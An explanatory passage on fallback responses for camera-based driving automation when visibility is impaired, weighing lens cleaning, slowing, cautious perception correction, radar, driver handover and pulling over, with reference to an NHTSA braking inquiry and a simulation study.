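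The least disruptive response is to remove the cause. A washer or wiper can clear dirt from the lens, and a change of exposure can reduce glare. A needless wash wastes only a little water, so the car can start one with little or no confirmation. These measures do not remove fog or dust in the air.

Slowing down helps with any distortion that reduces how far away the perception model can recognise objects. With a half-second confirmation rule and a one-second reaction time, a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs 59 metres to stop, compared with 109 metres at 30 metres a second. But the slower car takes almost three minutes longer to travel 10 kilometres, and is more likely to be hit from behind by a faster car.

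Sudden braking on a false warning is worse than slowing gradually. NHTSA spent four years investigating unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, though the inquiry did not concern visibility monitors. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed the case on 2 July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low. The outcome suggests that needless braking can be tolerable, but it doesn't establish that for a monitor that brakes more often or harder than those cars did.

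The car can also keep driving but treat perception's output more cautiously, as Kees and colleagues do when they lower a pedestrian detector's threshold on poor images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies this idea to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. Before the drive, a neural network learns which true positions could have produced each perception estimate, given the perception model's errors in various kinds of weather. During the drive, the controller acts on the most dangerous of those positions. For instance, if the estimated gap is 40 metres but the true gap could be anything from 25 to 45, the car brakes as if it were 25.

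Miao and colleagues tested the correction in simulation on 45 scenarios in which cruise control based on a YOLO object detector and a lane-finding network had violated its safety limits. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%) and increased the time to complete the corrected scenarios by an average of 2.8%. They attribute the remaining failures to mismatches between the learned set of positions and the perception model's real errors. Experts also have to specify in advance which environmental conditions matter, so the method offers no assurance in a condition they left out. Because the original system had failed in all 45 scenarios, the 2.8% does not measure how much time the correction would add to ordinary drives.

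Adding radar avoids some of these compromises, because it works through fog and is not affected by glare. But it also adds hardware to every car, and engineers have to decide which sensor to trust when radar and cameras disagree. FSD can no longer rely on radar. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers concluded, and NHTSA has asked for all related material.

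Handing control to the driver needs no extra hardware, but the driver has to be attentive and have enough time to react. In fog or glare, the driver's view is probably poor too. A handover works better if the car has already slowed down, because it then travels a shorter distance while the driver reacts.

If the driver does not respond, the car can stop. However, a stationary car in a motorway lane is a serious hazard, especially in fog, when drivers behind may not see it in time to brake. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car must find the edge of the road and check for traffic with the same cameras whose view is impaired. It therefore has to start pulling over while those cameras still provide usable images, which requires an even earlier warning than a handover does.
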